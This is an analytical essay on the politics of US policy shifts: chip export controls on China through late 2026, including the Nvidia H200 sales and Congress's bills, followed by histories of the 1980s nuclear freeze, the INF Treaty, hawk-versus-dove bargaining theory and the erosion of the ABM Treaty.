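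Johnston's account of engagement's official aims is persuasive, but Clinton's speeches fit it less well. Although Clinton guaranteed nothing, he encouraged the public to expect a freer China, and legislators used that hope to justify their votes. Legro's theory depends on what people had been led to expect, so Campbell and Ratner's description matters more for explaining the politics of the change, even if Johnston's is better history. The claim that engagement had failed influenced policy before anyone had tested it properly.

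### Keeping the largest possible lead

For years, U.S. policy on chips and chipmaking equipment was to keep China a few generations behind. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that this "sliding scale" was no longer enough and that, for technologies such as advanced chips, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

The difference grows with time. Suppose the best chips double in performance every two years. If the old rule keeps China's imports four years behind, American buyers always have chips four times as fast. If the government instead fixes a ceiling at the performance of China's current imports, the ratio rises from four to eight after two years and to 64 after eight. China can then narrow the gap only by making its own chips or smuggling better ones, so the government also has to restrict chipmaking machines.

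The Commerce Department's rules of October 7, 2022, did both. They required licences, which officials would normally refuse, for chips above a performance limit and for the equipment to make advanced chips in China. They also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. The performance limit was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's A100, then in wide use for training AI models, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992.

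The 2022 limit applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, so Nvidia sold China a version with a slower connection, called the A800. Commerce closed that loophole in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20. It scores about 2,400, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. These redesigns were legal, and they showed officials how hard it is to write a technical limit that a determined supplier can't design around.

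The Biden administration presented all this as a continuation of the competition policy it had inherited, and it mostly was. It had also kept Trump's tariffs. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, chip controls were stricter than when he had left.

### Chips for sale again

In April 2025 the administration required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which effectively stopped sales. Three months later it reversed that decision. In August Trump said that the government would take 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales there. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 in return for 25 percent. The H200 scores nearly 16,000, more than three times the 2022 limit.

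Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued in person that Chinese developers would build on Nvidia's software if they could buy its chips, and would otherwise help Huawei build a rival system that could spread to other countries. Critics answered that Chinese AI companies were short of computing power and that Huawei could not make nearly enough chips to fill the gap. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had said in 2024 that chip restrictions were a bigger problem for the company than money. China also had leverage because it produces most of the world's refined rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It restricted exports of them in 2025 until the two governments agreed to a truce in October.

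Nvidia's newest generation of chips in 2025 was Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200. Selling China the H200 but not Blackwell therefore brought back something close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected. But Trump did not return to engagement. The National Security Strategy of December 2025 still criticised decades of mistaken assumptions that open markets would bring China into a rules-based order. In Legro's terms, the old idea had not returned, and the debate was now about which replacement the country had chosen.

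Actual sales were small. Nvidia said that the H200 licences granted in May 2026 had attracted little interest, and that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, describes documents showing that the administration had approved huge sales to Chinese companies. These accounts can both be true, because a licence doesn't oblige anyone to buy, and the Chinese government had been discouraging purchases of American chips. Low sales also weaken the arguments on both sides, since chips that Chinese developers weren't buying could hardly keep them loyal to Nvidia and could do only limited harm.

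### Congress tries to take the decision back

Congress has tried to limit the president's discretion since 2025. That year the Senate's defence bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. Nvidia lobbied against it, Huang met Trump and members of Congress, and negotiators left it out of the final bill in December. Trump announced the H200 decision at almost the same time.

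Four bills led the effort in 2026:

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track where such chips are, to prevent smuggling.
- The Match Act would press allied countries to stop selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment bound for China, and would apply American controls to their firms if they refused.
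- The Remote Access Security Act would help the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad.

The chip bills had support from both parties before any scandal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March. *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (WBIW, 2026) reported that Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the Overwatch bill into the Senate's defence bill in July. The Chip Security and Match bills were to go in with it. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that the Chinese embassy "firmly" rejected what it called negative content about China.

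Industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, wrote to congressional leaders in September to keep the tracking requirement out. They argued that foreign customers would stop trusting American products if they thought Washington controlled them. The objection is serious because a chip that reports its location to satisfy one government may look like a spying device to another. The Dutch government objected to the Match Act on behalf of ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits on chips. Anthropic did not join the lobbying, according to an Axios report that Roll Call cited. As in the campaign that defeated encryption controls, large companies warned about lost markets, but this coalition lacked the civil liberties groups, small-government conservatives and ordinary users who made the earlier campaign hard to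 dismiss.

Democrats had a partisan reason to press harder. During Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, accused Trump of negotiating away the country's export controls. The White House replied that its controls were the most rigorous in modern history and that Biden had let critical technology flow abroad.

### The allegations about Nvidia's chief executive

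On November 8, 2026, the New York Times reported that Huang had had an affair with a businesswoman whom American intelligence agencies suspect of being a Chinese spy. Beijing denies that she is one. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. Huang apologised for being unfaithful to his wife. Other reports, citing Nvidia employees, alleged a relationship with an executive who reported to him, which added to the calls for him to step down (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*). He resigned on November 12.

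The same day, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said he saw "a developing consensus in Congress" for limiting China's access to advanced chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). White House officials were discussing whether to push out the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whom lawmakers had criticised for refusing to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist. Reuters also reported that Chinese AI companies were hurrying to rent Nvidia-powered computing abroad in case Washington blocked it.

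Huang was out for eleven days. Trump publicly called for his return, and administration officials spent a weekend planning it and offered Nvidia assurances (CBS News, 2026, *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*). On November 23, the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, only days after rejecting his offer to come back. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Citing the attorney general, he also said that officials had nothing to suggest that Huang had broken the law and saw no security risk in his return (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Several congressional inquiries continued, and Huang was due to answer questions from three House committees. Federal investigators were looking into whether anyone had illegally rerouted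 chips to China, and the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms.

The affair made it politically riskier for legislators to be seen helping Nvidia, but it doesn't seem to have been a focusing event that broke the company's hold on the policy. The bills were ready months earlier, and the allegations don't bear directly on whether selling the H200 is wise.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

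The House passed its version of the defence bill on July 22 by only 216 to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version for the same reason the week before (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The rule for the House debate also tied the bill to stricter identity checks for voters, which Trump wanted and the Senate would not pass. Both chambers then postponed the defence bill until after the elections.

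On December 3 Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His committee oversees export controls, and his was the last approval needed to add three of the bills to the defense bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the Overwatch bill would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, while Washington allows sales of the H200 case by case. If so, the bill would temporarily write the administration's current policy into law rather than restore the 2022 policy. It would still give supporters something, since a president could not trade away Blackwell chips in a negotiation with Xi while the ban was in force.

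The division headings in the December 8 text from the U.S. House of Representatives mention neither export controls nor the voter identity bill, although chip measures could be in the State Department division or among the miscellaneous provisions. The December 8 text still needed a vote in each chamber and Trump's signature. If he vetoed it, Congress could override him, as it did on the defence bill in January 2021, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate.

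### What caused the change

Chinese conduct is the strongest single explanation, partly because other democracies also hardened their policies toward China. Australia barred Huawei from its 5G networks in August 2018, the European Union called China a "systemic rival" in 2019, and Britain decided to remove Huawei from its own 5G networks in 2020. Their leaders, experts and job markets were different from those in the United States, but they were all dealing with Xi. Conduct explains the timing less well, because the Chinese government's killing of protesters in 1989 was worse than most of what Americans complained about in 2016 and did not end engagement.

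The job losses came mostly before 2010, and the strategy changed seven years later. They probably influenced it through the 2016 election. Autor and colleagues calculated that if imports from China had grown half as fast, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have voted for Hillary Clinton, making her president. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model of a very close election. A Clinton presidency would not have saved engagement, because her advisers were also turning against it. But without Trump, the tariffs would probably have been much smaller and the change slower.

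Public opinion shifted after policy did. In Pew Research Center polls, 47 percent of Americans had an unfavourable view of China in both 2017 and 2018. The share rose to 60 percent in 2019 and 73 percent in 2020, after the strategy papers, the tariffs and the 2018 laws. The pandemic contributed to the 2020 increase.

Trump's choice of officials mattered more than his own views, which shifted between imposing tariffs and seeking deals. He gave power to people who already had a policy to replace engagement, and Biden's team, which included two Democrats who had helped write it, kept it. About a hundred scholars, former diplomats and other specialists objected to the new policy in a July 2019 open letter, *China Is Not an Enemy*, but a rival letter supporting the policy soon gathered more signatures. The objectors had standing and knowledge, but few held office, and they agreed on no alternative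 beyond a more careful mixture of competition and cooperation.

Opponents of the present controls are similarly divided. They all object to the policy of seeking the largest possible lead, but Nvidia wants to sell chips, other companies want predictable rules, some scholars want fewer barriers to research, and some people who worry about AI want Washington to negotiate limits with Beijing. The sales that chip companies want would make a deal to slow AI development harder to enforce, because the more advanced chips China holds, the weaker an American threat to withhold them.

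## How public movements and hawkish leaders changed nuclear policy in the 1980s

Americans who objected to the nuclear build-up of the early 1980s united behind a proposal that any voter could understand, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. People who object to the present chip controls have not agreed on what should replace them. The nuclear freeze movement never got its proposal into law, but in 1987 Ronald Reagan, who had opposed the freeze from the start, signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles.

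### From western Massachusetts to the House

Both parties supported the build-up. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers. He went ahead with the ten-warhead MX missile and approved plans for a limited nuclear war. Reagan added the B-1 bomber, a new submarine missile and the country's largest peacetime defence budget to date. This agreement between the parties was too new to count as a settled consensus, but few politicians in 1980 wanted to argue against it.

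Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wrote the freeze proposal that April. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* recounts earlier calls for a freeze. In 1979 Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, had proposed a freeze on deploying long-range weapons, and a Quaker organisation had called for the United States to freeze its arsenal alone. Forsberg's four-page proposal asked both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop, which met the obvious objection to a one-sided freeze, and it covered testing and production as well as deployment.

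Over nine months, Randall Kehler, a peace activist who had served 22 months in prison for refusing to cooperate with the draft, and other volunteers collected 12,000 signatures to put a nuclear freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. In November 1980, the freeze won in 30 of the 33 communities there that Reagan carried.

Reagan's officials then helped the movement recruit by talking openly about fighting a nuclear war. A Newsweek poll in March 1982 found that a third of respondents thought his policies were making such a war more likely. Sixty percent favoured a freeze, although 43 percent had not heard of the campaign for one. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the campaign drew in nearly every peace group and many mainstream churches, professional bodies and unions. On June 12, 1982, as many as a million people marched through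 New York to Central Park, the largest political demonstration in the country's history up to then. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in all but Arizona, with about 60 percent of the vote overall.

Congress was harder to win over. In August 1982 the House rejected a freeze resolution by 204 to 202. The Democrats gained 26 House seats in November, and on May 4, 1983, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. Opponents had spent weeks amending it, and one amendment would have cancelled the freeze if the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on reductions within a set time. The resolution only concerned what the president should negotiate, so members could vote for it and still fund new weapons. Three weeks later the House released money for the MX missile by 239 to 186. In October the Senate tabled the freeze by 58 to 40, and Reagan could have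 vetoed it even if it had passed.

Maar blames politicians who used the freeze movement's popularity to win elections and then watered down its proposal. In March 1983, Reagan also offered a rival answer to the fear of nuclear war, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down missiles from space. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won 49 states.

### How the pressure reached the White House

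The White House took the movement more seriously than it admitted. In April 1982 William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote that the freeze "may be the most important national security opportunity and challenge" of the administration. Another aide, Red Cavaney, warned that neutralising the movement completely would be "exceedingly difficult". He advised against mocking people whose views might rest on moral conviction, and suggested working through the press and friendly think tanks. James Cicconi, who worked for the chief of staff, wanted the administration to adopt the word "freeze" to win over some of the movement's supporters. By the end of May a White House group was coordinating the campaign against the movement.

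These memos, which Maar found in Reagan's presidential library, show that the movement worried the White House, but not that it changed policy. A president who intended to change nothing would need a public relations campaign even more.

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018) that Reagan wanted to finish rebuilding the arsenal before negotiating, but that the freeze movement made the administration start talks sooner and hurry its own proposals. Talks on long-range weapons opened in Geneva on June 29, 1982, seventeen days after the New York march. Knopf had joined the freeze protests as a student, but he credits them with only limited influence. In his account, protest helped put arms control on the agenda and could matter again when a treaty needed Senate votes, but it had little influence on the details once serious bargaining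 began. His earlier statistical analysis, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek talks on strategic weapons during the Cold War.

Starting talks was a modest achievement, because the Reagan administration's opening proposal demanded deep cuts in land-based missiles, where the Soviet Union was strongest. The journalist Strobe Talbott suggested that the talks, known as START, should be called STALL. Some pressure also came from Congress, where in 1983 a group of House Democrats, including Les Aspin and Al Gore, agreed to vote for the MX missile in exchange for a more flexible American position in Geneva. Freeze supporters thought this was a terrible bargain, but their movement had given moderate members a reason to ask for something in return.

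The protests had their clearest effect on policy in a separate dispute over missiles in Europe. In December 1979 NATO agreed to station 572 American missiles in western Europe from 1983, to counter Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at the region, and to offer negotiations in the meantime. Huge crowds protested in European capitals. On November 18, 1981, Reagan offered the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and similar weapons. That evening Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the activist Mary Kaldor with a chuckle that the idea had come from the protesters' banners, which said "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20". According to the History News Network article that recounts this exchange, the administration adopted its critics' position to weaken them. Many observers thought the offer was meant to fail, since it asked Moscow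 to give up missiles it already had if NATO cancelled missiles it had not yet deployed.

### What produced the INF Treaty

Moscow did refuse the zero option. The first American missiles arrived in Western Europe in November 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out. Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while inspectors from each side watched. The treaty extended the zero option to a wider range of missiles and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019.

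Supporters of the missile deployments have a strong argument that the movement was wrong to oppose them. A freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet Union with hundreds of SS-20s and NATO with nothing comparable, and the American missiles gave Moscow a reason to trade away its own. But the Soviet Union immediately responded by walking out of the arms talks, and it rejected Reagan's terms for more than three years after the missiles arrived.

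The biggest change between 1983 and 1987 was Gorbachev's becoming Soviet leader. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, describes how he replaced the veteran foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, with an ally and gave ground on old disputes such as inspections and whether to count British and French weapons. He did not need voters' approval, so he could move quickly. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 he made any deal depend on limits to SDI, and the meeting collapsed. In February 1987 he dropped that condition for a deal on missiles in Europe. Two weeks earlier the physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, had argued at a Moscow forum for separating the two issues. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, argues from Russian archives and interviews that peace activists and scientists from both countries influenced Soviet arms policy, an influence that accounts centred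 on the White House miss.

Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons also mattered. Some historians now argue that he always meant to abolish them. Maar objects that this leaves out domestic politics and the alarm that Reagan's build-up caused. Knopf suggests a link between the two views, citing some evidence that the freeze brought out an antinuclear streak that Reagan already had. At Reykjavik, when he had no more elections to win, Reagan discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons, which horrified several allies. Earlier that year, however, when Gorbachev proposed eliminating nuclear weapons by 2000, Reagan was still thinking about how a refusal would look. He wrote in his diary, "We'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down."

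Without Gorbachev there would almost certainly have been no treaty in 1987. The protests, mostly the European ones, help to explain its form. The zero option, which Reagan proposed in 1981 partly in answer to demonstrators, remained open for six years, and he could not easily withdraw it once Gorbachev accepted it. Caspar Weinberger, the hawkish defence secretary, could hardly call it reckless, because he had supported it in 1981. This is compatible with Knopf's finding that protest seldom affects the details, because in this case the opening offer contained most of them.

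The treaty did not carry out the freeze. The United States kept testing warheads and deployed 50 MX missiles. Part of the freeze came in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, when Congress imposed a moratorium on nuclear tests through an amendment that Hatfield helped write.

### Why a hawk can concede more cheaply

Richard Nixon's visit to China in February 1972 is the standard example of a leader acting against his reputation. Nixon had built his career on anti-communism, so few people suspected him of being soft on Beijing. *With Fear and Favor* (Crean 2017) describes the public reaction to the trip's announcement as euphoric, despite intense hostility to communist China. Mao Zedong told Nixon that he preferred dealing with rightists because they could do what the left only talked about.

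The theory starts from the fact that a president knows more about an adversary than voters do. If a dove says a deal is safe, voters can't tell whether the facts justify it or the president simply likes deals. A hawk dislikes deals, so a hawk's support is better evidence that one is safe. Conciliation also makes a hawk look moderate, which wins voters in the centre, while it makes a dove look extreme. And a hawk's own party, which is the most likely to attack a deal, is reluctant to attack its own president.

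Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested this with a series of survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*. In one of them, a representative sample of 1,200 Americans read about a fictional President Richards in 2027, during a tense dispute with China in the Arctic (Mattes and Weeks 2018). They randomly varied his party and whether he had a reputation as a hawk or a dove. Half of the respondents read that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled exercises, and the other half read that he had left things as they were.

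Withdrawing raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points and of the hawk by 12, a 23-point advantage for the hawk. The researchers then told respondents how China had reacted. If China took advantage, both presidents lost support, but the dove lost more. If China responded in a friendly way, respondents still penalised the dove but rewarded the hawk, the only case in which making peace improved a president's standing. Answers to follow-up questions supported two parts of the theory. Respondents were more confident that the policy was in the national interest when a hawk chose it, and they saw the conciliatory hawk as a moderate.

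### The price a dove pays

Senators voting on a treaty have the same problem as voters, because most of them are not arms experts. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, explain it with a mathematical model. Suppose the United States spends a share *m* of its resources on the military and its rival spends a share *f*. A politician's satisfaction is

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

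The first part is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's share of international influence multiplied by *g*, which measures how much the politician cares about influence. Hawks have a high *g*.

Suppose both countries spend 10 percent and are considering a treaty to cut to 5 percent. Suppose also that the hawk has a *g* of 0.4 and the dove has a *g* of 0.225. The table shows how satisfied each would be.

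| | No treaty | Both countries cut | The rival cheats and only the US cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.100 | 1.150 | 1.083 |
| Dove | 1.013 | 1.063 | 1.025 |

A hawk and a dove both want the treaty if the rival will keep it. If the rival will cheat, the hawk prefers no treaty, but the dove would still sign because the dove wants to spend less on weapons anyway. A senator can therefore infer that the treaty is safe if the hawk signs it, but learns nothing from seeing the dove sign.

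A dovish president can solve this by winning over an "endorser", a senator who knows the subject and is more hawkish than most colleagues. The endorser usually wants a concession in return, typically more spending on weapons the treaty doesn't cover. The endorsement is still credible when everyone knows about the concession, because the endorser would have demanded far more to support a dangerous treaty. Kreps and colleagues call the extra cost of these concessions a ratification premium.

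They then compared two pairs of similar agreements. Nixon's 1972 agreements with Moscow passed almost unanimously, and the new weapons that helped win over the Pentagon were ones he wanted anyway. Carter needed Sam Nunn's support for SALT II, and Nunn wanted defence spending to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year, not the 3 percent Carter had planned. Carter conceded about 4 percent on December 12, 1979, and the treaty still seemed within reach until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month. In the second pair, from after the Cold War, George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia relied on inspection rules from an older treaty and passed unanimously. Barack Obama's New START treaty of 2010 was similar in scale and had a newly negotiated inspection system, but it passed by only 71 to 26, after Obama had promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear arsenal.

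Two pairs of treaties are too few to show whether hawkish presidents win ratification more easily. Between Bush's treaty and Obama's, Russia invaded Georgia and the two parties moved further apart. Across all the major arms treaties since 1945, Democratic and Republican presidents have not had significantly different success rates. Dovish presidents can get treaties ratified, but they have to give up more in return.

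### The vote on the INF Treaty

On May 27, 1988, the Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, with 98 percent of voting Democrats and 91 percent of voting Republicans in favour. Conservative activists had compared Reagan to Neville Chamberlain, but only four Republican senators voted no. Goldfien notes that public approval of Reagan's Soviet policy rose as he negotiated more, whereas approval of Carter's had fallen as he sought cooperation.

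Reagan's hawkish reputation may have helped the INF Treaty through the Senate in 1988, but a Democratic president could probably have got it approved too, with a narrower margin and some promises about other weapons. If only a third of Republicans had voted yes, as on New START, the treaty would have had about 66 votes, just enough for the required two-thirds majority. Republican support would probably have been higher than that, because the Senate was far less partisan in 1988. The treaty was also easy to defend, since the Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The vote fits the theory that hawkish presidents can more easily win approval for arms control, but it isn't a strong test of it.

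Reagan's reputation may have mattered more in Moscow. Nixon visited Gorbachev in July 1986 and urged him to deal with Reagan instead of waiting for a more dovish successor, and Gorbachev needed little persuading. He wrote in 2004 that Reagan's most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people".

### Where the hawk's advantage runs out

The experiment's President Richards was fictional, and respondents knew little about him beyond his party and reputation. Real voters hear from opponents and commentators, and many don't follow the subject at all. In December 2010, 83 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they had heard little or nothing about New START. In the experiment, even the hawk lost some support for being conciliatory unless the other side reciprocated. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz add in *No, Trump can't count on a hawk's advantage in making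 peace* (2018) that voters now tend to disapprove of whatever the other party's president does, so a hawk has fewer people to win over.

A more basic difficulty is that a hawk's deal is usually believable because the hawk is known for not wanting deals. In the ratification model, a sufficiently hawkish president never signs a treaty, because even the smallest cuts the other side would accept are larger than that president would make. Only moderate hawks are therefore useful for reaching agreements. Hawks who conceded often would also lose the reputation that made their concessions convincing.

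Goldfien argues that a hawk who answers to voters is best matched with a dove who does not answer to voters, as Reagan was with Gorbachev, and finds the same pairing in the peace between Israel's Menachem Begin and Egypt's Anwar Sadat. Donald Trump had a hawk's reputation when he met Kim Jong Un in 2018 and 2019, but Kim was not a dove like Gorbachev, and North Korea kept its weapons. Reagan could also have won Senate approval for a treaty in his first term, but he reached no arms agreement with any of the three Soviet leaders who preceded Gorbachev.

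## How the limits on missile defence were undone

The INF Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty each lasted about thirty years. The Senate approved both almost unanimously, but that did little to protect them because a president can leave a treaty without asking the Senate. Supporters of missile defence lost the argument in 1972 but kept working on it and won in 2002, largely with methods that the arms controllers had used against them.

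### Why some reforms last

Lock-in is the set of laws, agencies, budgets and interests that make a new policy hard to reverse. Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* compares American domestic reforms that lasted with others that Congress later eroded. The reforms that lasted broke up the group that had run the old policy and changed who had a stake in the new one. In airline deregulation, for example, Congress ended federal control of fares and routes in 1978 and closed the agency responsible at the end of 1984. By then airlines had rebuilt their networks around the new rules, and no agency remained to argue for the old ones.

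The political scientist Patashnik told Grossmann, who hosts a political science podcast, that the fight continues after a law passes. The winning majority eventually loses power, and the losers regroup. He cited research showing that a new federal programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of being altered or ended in each year of its first decade. At 4.5 percent a year, about 63 percent would survive ten years unchanged. Laws that one party passes alone are also more likely to be repealed. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, complain that analysts usually ask whether a policy can pass and seldom whether it will build supporters afterwards.

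The ABM Treaty had support from both parties but created almost no constituency. No company or district gained money or jobs from the absence of a missile defence. The Army kept its research programme, which the treaty allowed, but the arms controllers lost much of their position inside the government. Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973 and replaced much of the senior staff of the arms control agency, partly to satisfy Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democratic senator.

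The treaty lasted three decades, although by Patashnik's reasoning it should have been fragile. It probably survived because it had a powerful foreign defender in the Soviet Union. While the Soviet Union existed, leaving the treaty risked a crisis with Moscow and a quarrel with the NATO allies.

### Team B

The hawks' counterattack began with a dispute over intelligence. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that American estimates had repeatedly understated the Soviet missile build-up. Members of the president's intelligence advisory board, including Edward Teller and John Foster, then asked for outsiders to check the CIA's work. William Colby, the CIA's director, refused in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed the next year. Policymakers had pressed for more convenient estimates for some time, according to *Breaking the ONE* (2022), a Wilson Center working paper.

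The best-known panel, Team B, assessed Soviet aims. It was led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, and included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz. The panel saw the same secret data as the CIA's analysts. Its report in December 1976 accused the analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. Team B concluded that Moscow wanted superiority and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. The press reported the story within weeks.

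This changed which experts mattered. The physicists' case for the treaty rested on what weapons could do, and few people could dispute Hans Bethe's point about decoys. Pipes shifted the argument to Russian history and Soviet doctrine, on which physicists had no special authority. *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, his 1986 account, traced the idea that nuclear weapons were useful only for deterrence to the scientists who had designed them.

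Several of Team B's warnings proved badly wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but there were fewer than half that many. It suggested that the lack of evidence for a new Soviet method of finding submarines might mean the method was already in use. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet military spending had grown much more slowly since 1976 than the agency had thought. But Wohlstetter was right that some estimates in the 1960s had been too low, and Soviet planners did prepare to fight a nuclear war, whatever their leaders hoped. *From the Archives* (2025), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that favours a larger nuclear force, still presents Team B's report as a useful correction.

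### The Committee on the Present Danger

Nine days after Jimmy Carter won the 1976 election, Nitze, the former State Department official Eugene Rostow and others announced the Committee on the Present Danger. They took the name from a 1950 group that, according to Chivvis and colleagues, had helped promote the build-up called for in NSC-68. The new committee was a cross-party coalition that included Democrats who disliked Carter's foreign policy, the trade union leader Lane Kirkland, and David Packard, who had defended Safeguard in 1969.

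The Committee's first target was Paul Warnke, Carter's choice for chief negotiator with Moscow. The Senate confirmed him in March 1977 by 58 to 40, well short of the two-thirds needed to approve a treaty, so Carter knew two years before he signed SALT II that he might not have the votes for it. Committee members testified against the treaty and spoke around the country. They also gave Sam Nunn more leverage in bargaining over defence spending.

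It is hard to say how much the hawks contributed to the end of detente, the easing of tension between Washington and Moscow. *Killing Detente* (Cahn, 1998) uses declassified papers and interviews to examine domestic and international causes. Gerald Ford stopped using the word in early 1976, when Ronald Reagan was challenging him for the Republican nomination, and Soviet and Cuban intervention in Africa had angered members of both parties. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan finally stopped the SALT II treaty, which the hawks had made politically damaging for Carter, leaving him no votes to spare.

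Their larger success came after 1980. Reagan was a member of the committee, and about thirty other members took posts in his administration, including Nitze, Pipes and Rostow. *Team B*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, is about whether the outside experts of 1976 helped bring about the military build-up of the 1980s. They probably did, though mainly by supplying officials and arguments for a build-up that Carter had begun.

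### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On March 23, 1983, Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He had consulted few people, and much of the Pentagon learned of the plan only days before. But the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) had advocates outside the government, including Teller and Daniel Graham, a retired general who had served on Team B and founded a group to promote defences in space.

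SDI conflicted with the ABM Treaty, which banned testing and deploying space-based defences. In October 1985 the administration announced that a broader reading of the treaty would allow such tests. Nunn studied the negotiating record and rejected that reading. He and other Democrats got Congress to refuse money for tests that relied on it.

American and Soviet scientists doubted that SDI would work. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, Sagdeev recalls that a Soviet missile designer had proposed orbiting interceptors in the early 1980s, and that reviews by Soviet physicists exposed their weaknesses. By 1993 the United States had spent about $30 billion on SDI without deploying anything. But the programme had created a permanent agency with contractors and a budget, which the treaty never had. Bill Clinton's administration renamed the agency and turned it towards smaller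 threats. It is now the Missile Defense Agency.

### The Rumsfeld Commission and North Korea's rocket

A 1995 intelligence estimate concluded that no new country would be able to hit the 48 contiguous states with a missile for at least fifteen years. Republicans in Congress, who had promised a national missile defence in their 1994 platform, thought the analysts had slanted the estimate to suit Clinton. A review panel found no political interference but criticised some of the work. Congress had also created a commission, under Donald Rumsfeld, to assess the threat.

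The nine members of the Rumsfeld Commission had access to secret material, and they included Wolfowitz, who had also served on Team B. In July 1998 they reported unanimously that North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to do so, possibly with little warning. Richard Garwin, who had written the 1968 article against missile defence with Bethe, also signed the report. He accepted the warning but still thought that the proposed defence would fail against decoys. His signature helped the report's supporters, who could point to a leading critic who agreed about the threat.

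On August 31 North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan in a failed attempt to launch a satellite. American analysts had not expected a third stage, and the launch seemed to confirm the report. It did not change the Senate at once, though it looks like a textbook focusing event. A bill to require a missile defence had won 59 votes in May, one short of the 60 it needed, and it won 59 again nine days after the launch.

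In January 1999 the administration budgeted money for a possible deployment, and in March it dropped its veto threat after senators added two amendments, one of which endorsed further negotiated nuclear cuts with Russia. The Senate then passed the National Missile Defense Act by 97 to 3. The act made it policy to deploy a defence against limited attacks "as soon as is technologically possible".

Many of the 97 senators who voted for the law still supported the ABM Treaty. Clinton said he had not decided to deploy anything, and in September 2000, after two of the first three interception tests had failed, he left the decision to his successor. But the treaty prohibited a defence of the whole country, so the law committed the United States to a system it could not deploy without changing or leaving the treaty.

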